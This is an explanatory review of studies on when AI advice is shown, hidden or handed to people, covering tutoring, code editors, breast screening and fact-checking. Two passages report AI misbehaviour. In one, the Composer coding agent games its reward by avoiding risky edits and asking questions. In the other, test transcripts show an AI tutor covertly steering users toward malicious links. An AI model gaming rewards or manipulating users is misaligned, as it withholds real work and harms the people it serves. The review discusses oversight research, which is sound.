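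Even in the first experiment, people didn't learn significantly more with the learning policy than with constant recommendations. In the second, Cohen's d for this comparison, a measure much like Hedges' g, was −0.18 (confidence interval −0.48 to 0.11) for people with a high need for cognition and 0.19 (−0.15 to 0.54) for people with a low need. A moderate benefit for people with a low need for cognition therefore remains possible.

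In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition did best on the test when they always saw an explanation alone. They scored 66%, compared with 58% for those who always saw a recommendation as well (p = .04), and they were at least as accurate while they had help. For teaching this group, constant explanations would have worked as well as the trained policy.

There are several possible reasons why learning was harder to improve:

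- The training data contained less information about it. The accuracy policy learned from about 3,400 answers, but the learning policy had only 852 test answers to learn from. Each of those had to serve as the result of four earlier questions.
- People had little time to learn. The second experiment offered only five questions with help per concept, down from seven in the first, because Buçinca and colleagues wanted longer tests. They think this cut may have weakened the effect.
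- Few forms of support are known to teach. Buçinca and colleagues knew of only one, explanations without recommendations, and one earlier study supporting it.
- The explanations left out part of the skill. In the preprint, which has an earlier title, Buçinca and colleagues point out that people had to balance goals against preferences, but the explanations only stated facts about exercises.

The scores also suggest that people learned very little with any form of support. People with a high need for cognition got 59% right alone in the first experiment and 61% to 63% on the final test, where guessing would give 50%. If no form of support teaches much, a policy that chooses among them can't improve learning much. Buçinca and colleagues suggest adding better teaching methods to the system's options, such as explanations that address common misconceptions. In another of their studies, these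 explanations improved learning more than conventional ones.

People's impressions of how much they learned wouldn't help a system select assistance that teaches them. In the second experiment, people with a high need for cognition felt they had learned more with the accuracy and combined policies than with constant recommendations, but their test results didn't show greater learning. Across participants, perceived and actual learning were unrelated.

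### People can think about bad advice and still follow it

Researchers often assume that people overrely on AI because they don't think about its advice. If so, support that makes people think should both teach them more and reduce overreliance.

Explanations alone didn't fit this pattern. In the first experiment, when the AI was wrong, people answered incorrectly 72% of the time with an explanation alone, compared with 63% with a recommendation and explanation and 58% with the on-demand button. This comparison wasn't fully randomized, because the trained policies chose which help each person saw. But the second experiment randomly assigned people to always get explanations or always get recommendations. Among those with a low need for cognition, explanations led to significantly more learning and significantly more overreliance.

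People may have thought about the misleading explanation and found it convincing. Another possibility, which Buçinca and colleagues suggest, is that an explanation praising an exercise in one set looked like a recommendation for that set. The person would then have received the AI's wrong answer without a label identifying it as the AI's suggestion.

The accuracy of the explanations also matters for learning. Even when the AI was wrong, participants read a true fact about exercise that they could use later. The learning policies therefore made similar choices whether the AI was right or wrong. A real model's mistaken advice may come with a false explanation, and a policy that shows it to help people learn could teach them something untrue.

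### What another organisation would need

Offline learning avoids experimenting on people during use, but it still requires an earlier experiment, which most existing records can't replace. If a hospital's system has always shown its recommendation, its records contain no decisions made without one, so Q-learning can't estimate the value of withholding it. The hospital would have to show recommendations to some doctors at random and withhold them from others, including when the recommendations were wrong.

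The data needed also grows quickly as inputs are added. In the exercise study, each combination of state and support occurred 12.7 times on average. Adding one more yes-or-no input, such as whether the person is tired, would halve that. A realistic confidence score, used in place of the AI's known correctness, would need several levels, and each level would be a less reliable guide to whether to hide the recommendation. More advanced algorithms can share information between similar states, but Buçinca and colleagues used the simplest kind, which treats every state separately.

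The system also updated its record of each person's knowledge after every answer, so it works best, like Modiste, where correct answers arrive quickly.

Buçinca and colleagues expect their results to extend to experts, because earlier studies found that experts and online participants use AI advice in similar ways. They also argue that choosing exercises resembles choosing a treatment. But doctors start with far more knowledge than people who score 59% on two-option questions, so they may gain less from a basic fact and have more skill to lose.

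### Skill over months and years

The second experiment took people about 14 minutes, so its final test measured what they remembered a few minutes after the help ended. The changes in first predictions that Noti and Chen saw in their pretrial experiment were also measured over a short period. A form of support could do well on such a test without building lasting skill, or it could show a small effect that grows over a year.

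*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study the long-term effects of relying on AI. In the model, people gain skill by practising and lose it when they leave work to the AI. If they leave a fixed share of work to the AI, their skill settles at a single level. But if they rely on the AI more whenever it seems to outperform them, there are two possible outcomes, and small differences in initial skill or reliance can determine which one a person reaches. AI help can then raise performance at first but eventually leave it lower than if the person had never used AI.

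This suggests that display policies could reserve a fixed share of questions for unaided work, which none of the experiments has tested. Doing so would stop reliance from growing with the AI's apparent success. In the model, that removes the split between two outcomes, although the person's skill could still settle at a low level if the share were too small. How large it should be depends on how fast people lose the skill, which the model can't determine.

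The accuracy policy in the exercise study gives people unaided practice mainly on questions where the AI is wrong. With a more accurate AI, those questions would be rarer, so people would get less practice at the cases where they most need to correct it. A policy designed to preserve skill would sometimes have to withhold correct advice too, even though people would make a few more mistakes.

*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes a different approach for tasks in which a person and an AI share control, such as performance driving. The method accounts for how assistance affects the user's skill, and it doesn't need a full model of how people learn to estimate where the user can learn. That could reduce the need for a long series of tests before the system can start, which made up a large part of the work in the exercise study.

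To check whether a system preserves skill, an organisation must sometimes have people work without AI help. In real work, each check withholds help that might have prevented a mistake, so the organisation has to decide which cases are safe enough to use.

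## Do the gains appear in systems in everyday use?

Science tutors, code editors and breast-screening programmes already select help case by case for large numbers of people. These systems differ in what they choose, what their designers try to improve and what the designers compare them with.

| Setting | What the system chooses | What its designers optimise | Comparison behind the main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
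| Science tutoring | Which help a student sees after a wrong answer | The student's second try and results over the whole session | Help chosen at random, in a randomised test |
| Code editors | Whether to suggest code, and what code | Mainly whether programmers accept the suggestion | The same company's previous model |
| Breast screening | Whether to mark a scan as normal, warn the radiologist or show nothing | Few cancers among scans marked normal, few false alarms among warnings | Scans that radiologists chose to read without AI |

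### Choosing hints for a million students

CK-12, a US non-profit, offers free online science courses with practice questions. When a student gets a question wrong, the system shows one piece of help, or none, and asks them to try again. The help may be a short hint, a paragraph from the lesson or definitions of key words. On some questions, the system can also remove a wrong option or reveal the first letter of the answer. Subject experts wrote all the help, and the learning algorithm only chooses which piece to show, so students face little risk of following wrong advice.

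*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) uses records from about a million middle and high school students in six courses. For several months, the system chose help at random, more than 23.8 million times. The researchers analysed 43,355 options, including "no help", on 10,210 questions where they had at least 100 results for each option. In an earlier trial that they cite, a bandit algorithm had an average of 6.5 results per option and did only slightly better than random choice.

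The choice can matter a lot. These are the results for one biology question about proteins in cell membranes:

| Help shown | Right on second try | Estimated ability at end of session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | −0.17 |
| Hint: what "mono-" means | 69% | 0.20 |
| Hint: what "integral" means | 26% | −0.22 |
| Paragraph from the lesson | 77% | 0.09 |
| Definitions of key words | 26% | −0.23 |

The ability estimate comes from a more complex model related to the Rasch model and uses the student's first answers to all the questions in the session. The paragraph helped most on the second try, but students who saw the "mono-" hint finished with the highest estimated ability. Each ability estimate has a margin of error of about 0.12, so the hint's lead over the paragraph could be due to chance.

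To examine this conflict more widely, Schmucker and colleagues took the 178 biology questions, out of 1,336, where the choice of help had a detectable effect on ability. They trained one policy for each aim and one for both, using this reward:

reward = 0.4 × (1 if the second try is right, otherwise 0) + 0.6 × ability at the end of the session

| Policy | Right on second try | Ability |
|---|---|---|
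| Random choice | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| Trained for the second try | 67.2% | 0.250 |
| Trained for ability | 60.6% | 0.332 |
| Trained for both | 63.7% | 0.332 |

A designer who wants the highest ability gets fewer correct second tries, but the combined policy loses only about half as many as the policy trained for ability alone. The size of this tradeoff is uncertain because the margins of error on ability are about 0.11, and choosing questions for their differences in ability probably exaggerates those differences.

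Ability is also much harder to learn from. Across the six courses, the choice of help made a detectable difference to second tries on about 70% of questions, but to ability on only 11%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Judging by the variation Schmucker and colleagues report for biology, detecting a typical difference in ability takes roughly nine times as much data as detecting one in second tries. For each question, their final method therefore optimises the second try unless the data clearly favour a different choice, in which case it optimises the combined reward.

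Even the ability measure covers only one practice session. It can't show whether students remembered more a month later.

### How to score a policy on old data

Because help was chosen at random, researchers could estimate how a new policy would perform before trying it on anyone. For each question, they could look at how students did when they received the help the new policy would have chosen.

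If the old system showed some forms of support more often than others, those records need reweighting. Each matching record counts as 1 divided by the chance that the old system would make that choice. In this invented example, 100 students answered each of three questions:

| Question | New policy's choice | Chance under old system | Matching students | Right | Weight | Weighted number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
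| A | Paragraph | 20% | 20 | 14 | 5 | 70 |
| B | Hint | 50% | 50 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| C | No help | 80% | 80 | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

The weighted total is 180 out of 300, so students should get 60% right under the new policy. Without the weights, the matching students got 84 out of 150 right, or 56%. That is too low because question C, the hardest of the three, counts four times as much as question A.

CK-12's random policy was equally likely to show each option on a question, so Schmucker and colleagues could average the results for each option. But the option with the best average can look better than it is through luck. If five hints each have a true success rate of 50% and 100 students try each one, the best result will be about 6 percentage points too high on average. The researchers therefore chose the help using 80% of the sessions and scored it on the other 20%, repeating this with different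 splits.

Reweighting is unreliable for forms of support that the old system rarely showed. If the system showed a form only 1% of the time, each matching record has a weight of 100, so a few lucky answers can change the result. If it never showed that form, reweighting can't be used to evaluate it. The method also assumes that people will react to a form of support as they did before, which may not hold if the new policy shows advice less often.

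### The learned policy in live use

Schmucker and colleagues then randomly assigned more than 166,000 live practice sessions to the learned policy or to random help. The learned policy did better on average in all six courses. In biology, it raised the share of second tries that were correct from 58.5% to 68.3%, and the share of sessions in which students reached the target of ten correct answers from 67.6% to 71.2%. The gains were smallest in physics, where correct second tries rose from 52.8% to 56.8% and sessions reaching the target rose from 47.5% to 48.6%, though the rise in sessions reaching the target could be due to chance. Physics also gave the policy the fewest help options to choose from per question.

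This is strong evidence that the system learned something useful, but random help is a weak baseline because it includes the hints that make students do worse. A designer without data might show the lesson paragraph every time. On past data from 1,175 biology questions, always showing the paragraph gave 61.5% correct second tries, compared with 67.3% for the learned policy. The share of completed sessions was almost the same, at 83.7% and 84.0%. Choosing the help for each question therefore seems to raise correct second tries by about 6 percentage points and completion by very little.

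Withholding help probably contributed little to the gain. The learned policy chose "no help" on only 2% to 7% of biology questions, depending on the type of question.

### Personal features added almost nothing

The learned policy gives every student the same help on the same question. Schmucker and colleagues also tested whether it should adapt the help to each student, using 20 features such as current ability, response time and past success after getting help.

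For 8% of the options tested, the effect on students' final ability varied with their current ability. But such differences justify personalised help only if they change which help is best for each student.

The researchers therefore checked, for each of about 7,500 options, whether giving it to selected students would work better than giving everyone the best option for that question. Selecting students this way significantly improved second tries for three options and final ability for one. It did not significantly affect completed sessions for any option.

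This is by far the largest test of personalised help covered here, and it supports the doubts raised by Swaroop and colleagues' much smaller experiment with swapped policies. But it tested each option separately, so it could have missed small benefits that add up over many questions. Most of the questions also tested recall, and Schmucker and colleagues expect that students' needs may differ more on questions that require deeper understanding.

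The system also already adapted to the student in one way, by offering this help only after a wrong answer. Students who didn't need help on a question were therefore mostly not offered it, which may be why using further information about them improved results so little. A system that shows advice before the person answers can't use a wrong answer to tell who needs help.

### Hiding code suggestions that programmers would reject

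Code editors can suggest the next few lines while a programmer types. Reading a suggestion takes time even if the programmer rejects it, so it may be better to show nothing when rejection is likely.

An early research design decides in two stages whether to show a code suggestion whenever the programmer pauses. One model first predicts from the existing code whether the programmer would accept a suggestion. If that seems unlikely, the editor doesn't generate one. Otherwise, a second model examines the finished suggestion and can still hide it. In records of 168,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers, the design could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, of which programmers would have rejected 95%. This was calculated from past data, so it doesn't show how programmers would have worked with fewer suggestions.

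Commercial editors have used similar filters. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) cites a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. The analysis found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain guess that the score predicted whether the programmer would accept the suggestion.

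Cursor, a competing editor, trains the suggestion model itself to stay silent. Its Tab feature handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company uses people's responses as rewards for reinforcement learning. In the company's simplified example, the model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

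0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above 0 only if p is above 25%, so the model gets the most reward by showing only suggestions above that level. At this threshold, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones, and at 15% it would make up for nearly six. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the length of the suggestion.

Cursor needs fresh data after every update, whereas Buçinca and colleagues trained their policies on stored data. Cursor's training method updates the model using its own recent choices, and records from an older version can change the model in the wrong way. The company therefore releases a new version, collects responses and trains again. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

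Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changes (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487. If these figures are right, programmers get about the same amount of accepted help with fewer interruptions.

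The comparison can't show whether the gains came from better timing or better suggestions, because the training changed both. Running the old model with a filter that hid 21% of its suggestions would have helped to distinguish the two effects.

### Accepted code and better code

Acceptance is easy to record but an unreliable measure of whether a suggestion was worth showing. A programmer who accepts buggy code has overrelied on the AI, yet the system counts this as a success. A filter based on acceptance may also hide a correct suggestion from someone who is confidently wrong, just as TeamRules tends to leave mistakes uncorrected when people are unlikely to change their minds.

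GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code, and reports a 20% increase on that measure. This measure is closer to usefulness, though programmers can keep faulty code for a long time before they notice the fault.

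However, companies need some signal of failure. GitHub has another feature that suggests the next edit. It says that training on good examples alone couldn't teach the model what makes a suggestion bad, which was one reason it turned to reinforcement learning.

Penalising bad suggestions can teach a model to avoid difficult work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trained Composer, an AI agent that edits code on request, on users' responses. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward function didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the company changed the reward. Any display policy that scores silence as 0 and failed help as negative could develop the same problem. Its acceptance rate might even improve, because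 the model would skip the hard cases.

Cursor also compared versions of Composer in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. With the new version, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply. But the new version was also about 10% faster, which alone may have pleased users. The tests weren't designed to isolate the effect of choosing between editing and asking.

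All of these results come from companies measuring their own products. They show that code editors can reduce unwanted suggestions at very large scale. To find out whether programmers benefit, an independent researcher would have to randomly assign programmers to selective or constant suggestions, then measure how long tasks took and how many bugs remained.

### Breast screening in Germany

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

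Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied an AI system called Vara in this programme. The study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Vara.

The system gives every examination a score for how suspicious it looks, then uses two cut-offs to choose among three forms of support:

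- If the score is very low, it marks the examination "normal" in the radiologist's list before they open it. This happened for 57% of examinations.
- If the score is very high, it waits for the radiologist's own judgment. If they find nothing suspicious, it warns them, shows them where to look and asks them to reconsider. About 1.5% of examinations had scores this high.
- For the rest, it shows nothing.

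The system in PRAIM shows confident "normal" results before the radiologist answers and confident warnings afterward. It shows nothing for cases in the middle range, the kind in which AI estimates made radiologists in Moehring's study less accurate. PRAIM didn't test whether showing nothing was better for those cases.

After statistical adjustment, the results were:

| | With AI | Without AI | Relative difference (95% confidence interval) |
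|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to 1.7%) |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% | +20.5% (6.2% to 32.9%) |

Radiologists using AI therefore found about one more cancer per 1,000 women without recalling more women.

### What the warnings contributed

In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of the women recalled after a warning had cancer, more than twice the usual rate among recalled women.

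The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0, which suggests the selective warnings produced most of the extra detection. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, which assumes the second radiologist wouldn't have caught them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected were correct, and the researchers plan to examine this after two to three years of follow-up.

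The benefit of the "normal" mark is less clear. Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read examinations with the mark, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a mark nor a warning. But easy examinations are probably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers couldn't measure reading times without AI. Radiologists in the AI group kept reading the roughly 155,000 examinations that the system had marked normal, and found 20 cancers among them.

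More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk duct. Their detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Some would never have caused harm, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer follow-up should show whether the women screened with AI have fewer cancers between screenings.

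### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the viewer.

They could see the "normal" mark in their list before choosing. Some read the marked examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer initially lacked some useful functions. As a result, 59% of examinations in the AI group had a "normal" mark, compared with 53% in the control group. The researchers hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis.

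They estimated how likely each pair of radiologists was to use the AI viewer for examinations with and without a "normal" mark. They then gave the most weight to cases where the pair was about as likely to use the viewer as not, and little to cases where the choice was nearly certain.

Before the adjustment, the AI group's recall rate was 16% higher than the control group's (44.5 compared with 38.4 per 1,000). After it, the rate was 2.5% lower. The change was probably because radiologists who tended to recall more women also used the AI more. The gain in cancer detection was also smaller before the adjustment, with rates of 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group.

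In one of several checks on their method, Eisemann and colleagues looked for an effect where there shouldn't have been one and found a difference of 0.8%. The confidence interval was −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check can't rule out a moderate bias. The adjustment also separated examinations only by whether they had a "normal" mark. Among those without one, 3.7% in the AI group had scores high enough for a warning, compared with 3.3% in the control group. If that difference remained after the researchers accounted for who read the scans, it would slightly favour the AI.

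A randomised trial in Sweden, MASAI, makes a real benefit more plausible. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists in the trial found 20% more cancers with AI, although recalls rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. But MASAI tested a different arrangement, using AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each examination.

Screening systems also need maintenance after they enter use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial installation of Google's AI at 12 UK sites. Live scans differed enough from earlier ones that the cut-offs needed recalibration. For a system like Vara, such a shift could change which scans get a "normal" mark or a warning, even if the AI ranked scans as well as before.

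### Testing the selection itself

PRAIM compared selective AI help with no AI. To measure what selection adds, a trial would need a third group of radiologists who see the same AI's score on every examination. The tutoring comparison with constant paragraphs comes closest, but it used past data and expert-written help.

Such a trial would need nearly 290,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if constant display found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women and selective display found 10% more. Developers of a code editor that handles hundreds of millions of requests a day could run an equivalent test of how often users accept suggestions almost immediately, by randomly showing some of the suggestions that the editor's policy would hide. Measuring the quality of the finished code would take longer, because some faults appear only months later.

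## When is it better to let the AI decide some questions alone?

Every display policy described so far leaves the final decision to a person. Deferral lets the AI decide some questions alone. In the invented example from the first section, deferral did better than any display policy.

### Why a better AI leaves people less to add

Suppose a system always ends up with either the person's answer or the AI's. The highest accuracy it can reach is

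AI's accuracy + share of questions where only the person is right

If the AI is right on 70% of questions and the person is right on a third of the rest, their combined accuracy can be at most 80%. If the AI is right on 95% and the person is still right on a third of the rest, the maximum is 96.7%, and to reach it the system has to find the 1.7% of questions that only the person gets right. Handing a group of questions to the person raises accuracy only if the person does better than the AI on that group.

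Selective display has the same upper limit, and its results also depend on how people react to the advice. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a person replaces 5% of its correct answers with wrong ones, accuracy falls by 4.75 percentage points. The person would have to correct nearly all of the AI's mistakes to make up for that loss.

A designer can combine the two approaches. For each group of similar questions, the designer can compare the accuracy of the AI alone, the person alone, and the person with the AI's advice.

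### One curve that settles the design

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes a way to find the best human-AI combination without testing every possible design. Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment described in the first section. The figures here come from the paper's August 2026 version.

The method applies to yes-or-no questions. The AI gives each case a calibrated probability x that the answer is "yes". V(x) is the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing x. A designer can estimate V(x) by showing people the AI's probability on many cases and recording how often they are right at each value of x.

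If the AI decides alone, it answers "yes" when x is above 50% and "no" when it is below, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer compares this with V(x) and gives the case to whichever has the better chance. These are three points from their fact-checking experiment, where "yes" means that a statement is true:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right | Who should decide |
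|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI in this table, because they could always adopt its answer. Letting the AI decide alone improves accuracy only because real people sometimes keep their own answer when they should adopt the AI's.

The shape of V also determines how precisely the system should report the AI's probability. Suppose half the cases have a probability of 40% and half have 70%. The system can show the exact figures, or blur them by showing 55% for both. Exact figures give an accuracy halfway between V(40%) and V(70%), and blurred ones give V(55%). If V is convex (curved upwards like a bowl), exact figures are at least as good as blurred ones. If exact figures make people stop checking, V can have a hump in the middle, and blurring may then work better.

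Agarwal and colleagues call V a sufficient statistic because it is all the designer needs to know about people's behaviour. It includes the effects of their biases, their trust in the AI and their effort.

This relies on the strong assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, not on its wording. A message of 70% must also produce the same accuracy whether it covers cases the AI rated at exactly 70% or an even mix of cases it rated at 50% and 90%. This won't hold if the cases where the AI is confident are also easier for people. The assumption also rules out a scarcity effect, because V has to stay the same however often people see advice.

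### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people to judge whether 30 Wikipedia-based statements each were true. About 65% of the statements were. Participants saw the AI's probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access, would on its own have been right on 73.3% of the statements.

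The estimated V was roughly convex, and people did better than the AI only where the AI's probability was between 33% and 69%. The best design was therefore to let the AI decide every case outside that range and to show people its exact probability for the cases they decided. Agarwal and colleagues predicted the accuracy of this design and several alternatives, then tested them in September 2024 on new participants, who made 80,000 judgments.

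| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

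The best design beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points and beat people with constant advice by 2.6 (p < .001 for both). People therefore improved on the AI's results, but only when the AI made the decisions it was confident about. When people made every decision themselves, even seeing the AI's probability, they did slightly worse than the AI alone.

Withholding or blurring the AI's probability could not have closed that gap. V was convex, so showing the exact figure every time was already the best policy of that kind. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that also accounting for differences between people would add little here.

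Deferral also saved people a lot of time. Averaged over all statements, they spent 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the AI's probability, and 20 seconds under the best design. Withholding the probability on the cases people decided cut the 20 seconds to 16, and the 0.2-point loss in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = .44). Nearly all the benefit in this task came from dividing the work, because the AI's probability gives people little information when the AI is unsure.

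The predictions were close. The largest miss was for people working without the AI, who beat the prediction by 1.6 points. Agarwal and colleagues think this happened because statements on which the AI was confident were also somewhat easier for people, which breaks the assumption behind V. Together, the gaps between prediction and result are larger than chance would usually produce (p = .01). But the method ranked the main designs correctly, and testing every possible design would have been impossible.

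Participants underused the AI mainly because they overrated their own judgment. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise the accuracy of people who always saw the AI's advice by 1.7 points, while correcting their underweighting of the AI would add only 0.1. An earlier study found the opposite pattern in professional radiologists, who judged their own information well but discounted the AI's. The range of cases worth automating may therefore differ for professionals.

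### Does it help to ask for the person's view first?

Systems like Noti and Chen's need the person's initial answer on every case. To see what such answers could add, Agarwal and colleagues trained a statistical model to combine each participant's stated probability with the AI's. The model was right on 75.3% of statements, about the same as the 74.9% from the best design. Once the AI can decide some cases alone, asking people about every case seems to add almost no accuracy, and it takes much more of their time.

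This result was calculated from answers participants gave after seeing the AI's probability, so it doesn't test an answer-first design. The model also had that probability as an input, so it could partly correct for its influence on their answers, but it couldn't recover any thinking that people skipped. Participants spent about 4 seconds less per statement when they saw the AI's probability, though Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this made their own information only slightly less accurate. An answer-first experiment would therefore probably give a similar result on this task.

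The finding also depends on automation. When people had to decide every question, the combining model scored about 2 points higher than they did, so they weren't making full use of the information they had. An answer-first design might close some of that gap.

### What happens when the AI improves

Because V describes people, a designer can reuse it to predict the best arrangement for a new AI. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, on 5,000 of the statements. The figures below that involve people are predictions.

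| | AI alone | People decide everything and see the probability | Best design | Share people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, people would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Most of those statements are close to the edge of the range where people do better, so people are only slightly more accurate than the AI on them. Requiring a person to decide every statement would now lower accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, or about 34 extra mistakes per 1,000 statements.

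These predictions assume that people would react to a probability of 80% from GPT-5.6 Sol just as they did to one from GPT-4o. People might follow a model more if they know it is very good, and always showing its advice would then do less harm. However, Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset. The model is therefore probably more accurate than 86.4%, which would leave people even less to correct.

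### A test across 1,886 questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks beyond fact-checking. It uses 1,886 items from nine existing question sets, including logic puzzles, graduate-level science, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. About 420 people recruited online answered the items. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence.

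The researchers excluded one group of 300 factual questions because the AI got nearly all of them right. They used 40% of the remaining items to choose confidence thresholds and tested those thresholds on the other 952. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, while the majority answer from up to three people was right on 49.9%.

The best rules for dividing the work reached 69.3%. One of them used the people's answer only when their confidence was above one threshold and the AI's was below another. The gain of 0.4 points is about four items out of 952. Xu and colleagues calculate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it gives no real evidence that dividing the work helped.

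People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, which limited how much a system could gain by choosing between them. Even a system that always chose correctly would have scored about 78%. The overall scores imply that the AI was right and people wrong on about 28% of items, so a system that handed items to people at random would lose about three correct answers for each one it gained.

The AI's confidence didn't identify the 8.9%. Xu and colleagues report in an appendix that, on the transcripts about deception, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Across the whole collection, the right answer had higher confidence about 80% of the time, so low confidence was a reasonably good warning that the AI may be wrong.

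When the AI is unsure of an answer, people may do even worse. On the 122 test items where the AI was least confident for each kind of question, it got 37.7% right, while individual people got 28.4%. Many of these items were hard for everyone. Handing people every question the AI is unsure about, without estimating how well they will do, can easily make the system worse.

The type of question may be a better guide than confidence. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor secretly tried to get users to do something unsafe. People tended to catch social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards finding a researcher's email address, while the AI checking the transcripts tended to catch technical threats, such as suspicious links. A system could send each kind of check to whichever is better at it. However, this pattern comes from a small number of transcripts, and the researchers haven't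 tested such a rule.

### Why better answers from people barely changed the total

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the low-confidence items by showing a new group of participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But the best combined system still scored 69.3% on the full test, the same as without this help.

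People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly (p = .006) and by 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. Weighted by the number of questions, about two thirds of the improvement came from questions where the system could have used the AI's answer.

The low-confidence items were also only 13% of the test. If assisted people had decided all of them, their 0.6-point lead over the AI would have raised the total score by less than 0.1 points. When the assisted people's answers were combined by majority vote instead of scored individually, they got 47 of the 122 items right, and the AI got 46.

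Showing the answers also led people to repeat the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. People who rejected the suggestions were right 29% of the time.

In another form of support, the AI split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and asked people about the rest, without showing them a complete answer. This seemed to help with questions that required a chain of separate facts, but it failed on every transcript about deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The system produced ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious.

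Xu and colleagues care about these results because they want people to be able to oversee advanced AI. They argue that an AI monitor may share blind spots with the AI it monitors, and that people have to judge whether a system's behaviour matches what people want. They conclude that the main obstacles are getting the right decisions to people and helping them catch the AI's mistakes, and that people's own accuracy is less of a problem.

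Their data support the first part of this. On the low-confidence items, always choosing correctly between the people's majority answer and the AI's would have scored 53.3%, and none of the rules they tried got above 42%. But people's accuracy matters too, because it limits the score that even perfect choices could reach. The participants were laypeople, and some of the questions were written for specialists. Experts would probably be right on more of the items the AI missed, which would raise that limit.

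### What people infer when the AI hands them a case

Designers often estimate the value of deferral from old records of people's decisions. Those people didn't know that an AI had found the case too difficult, and knowing this might change how they work.

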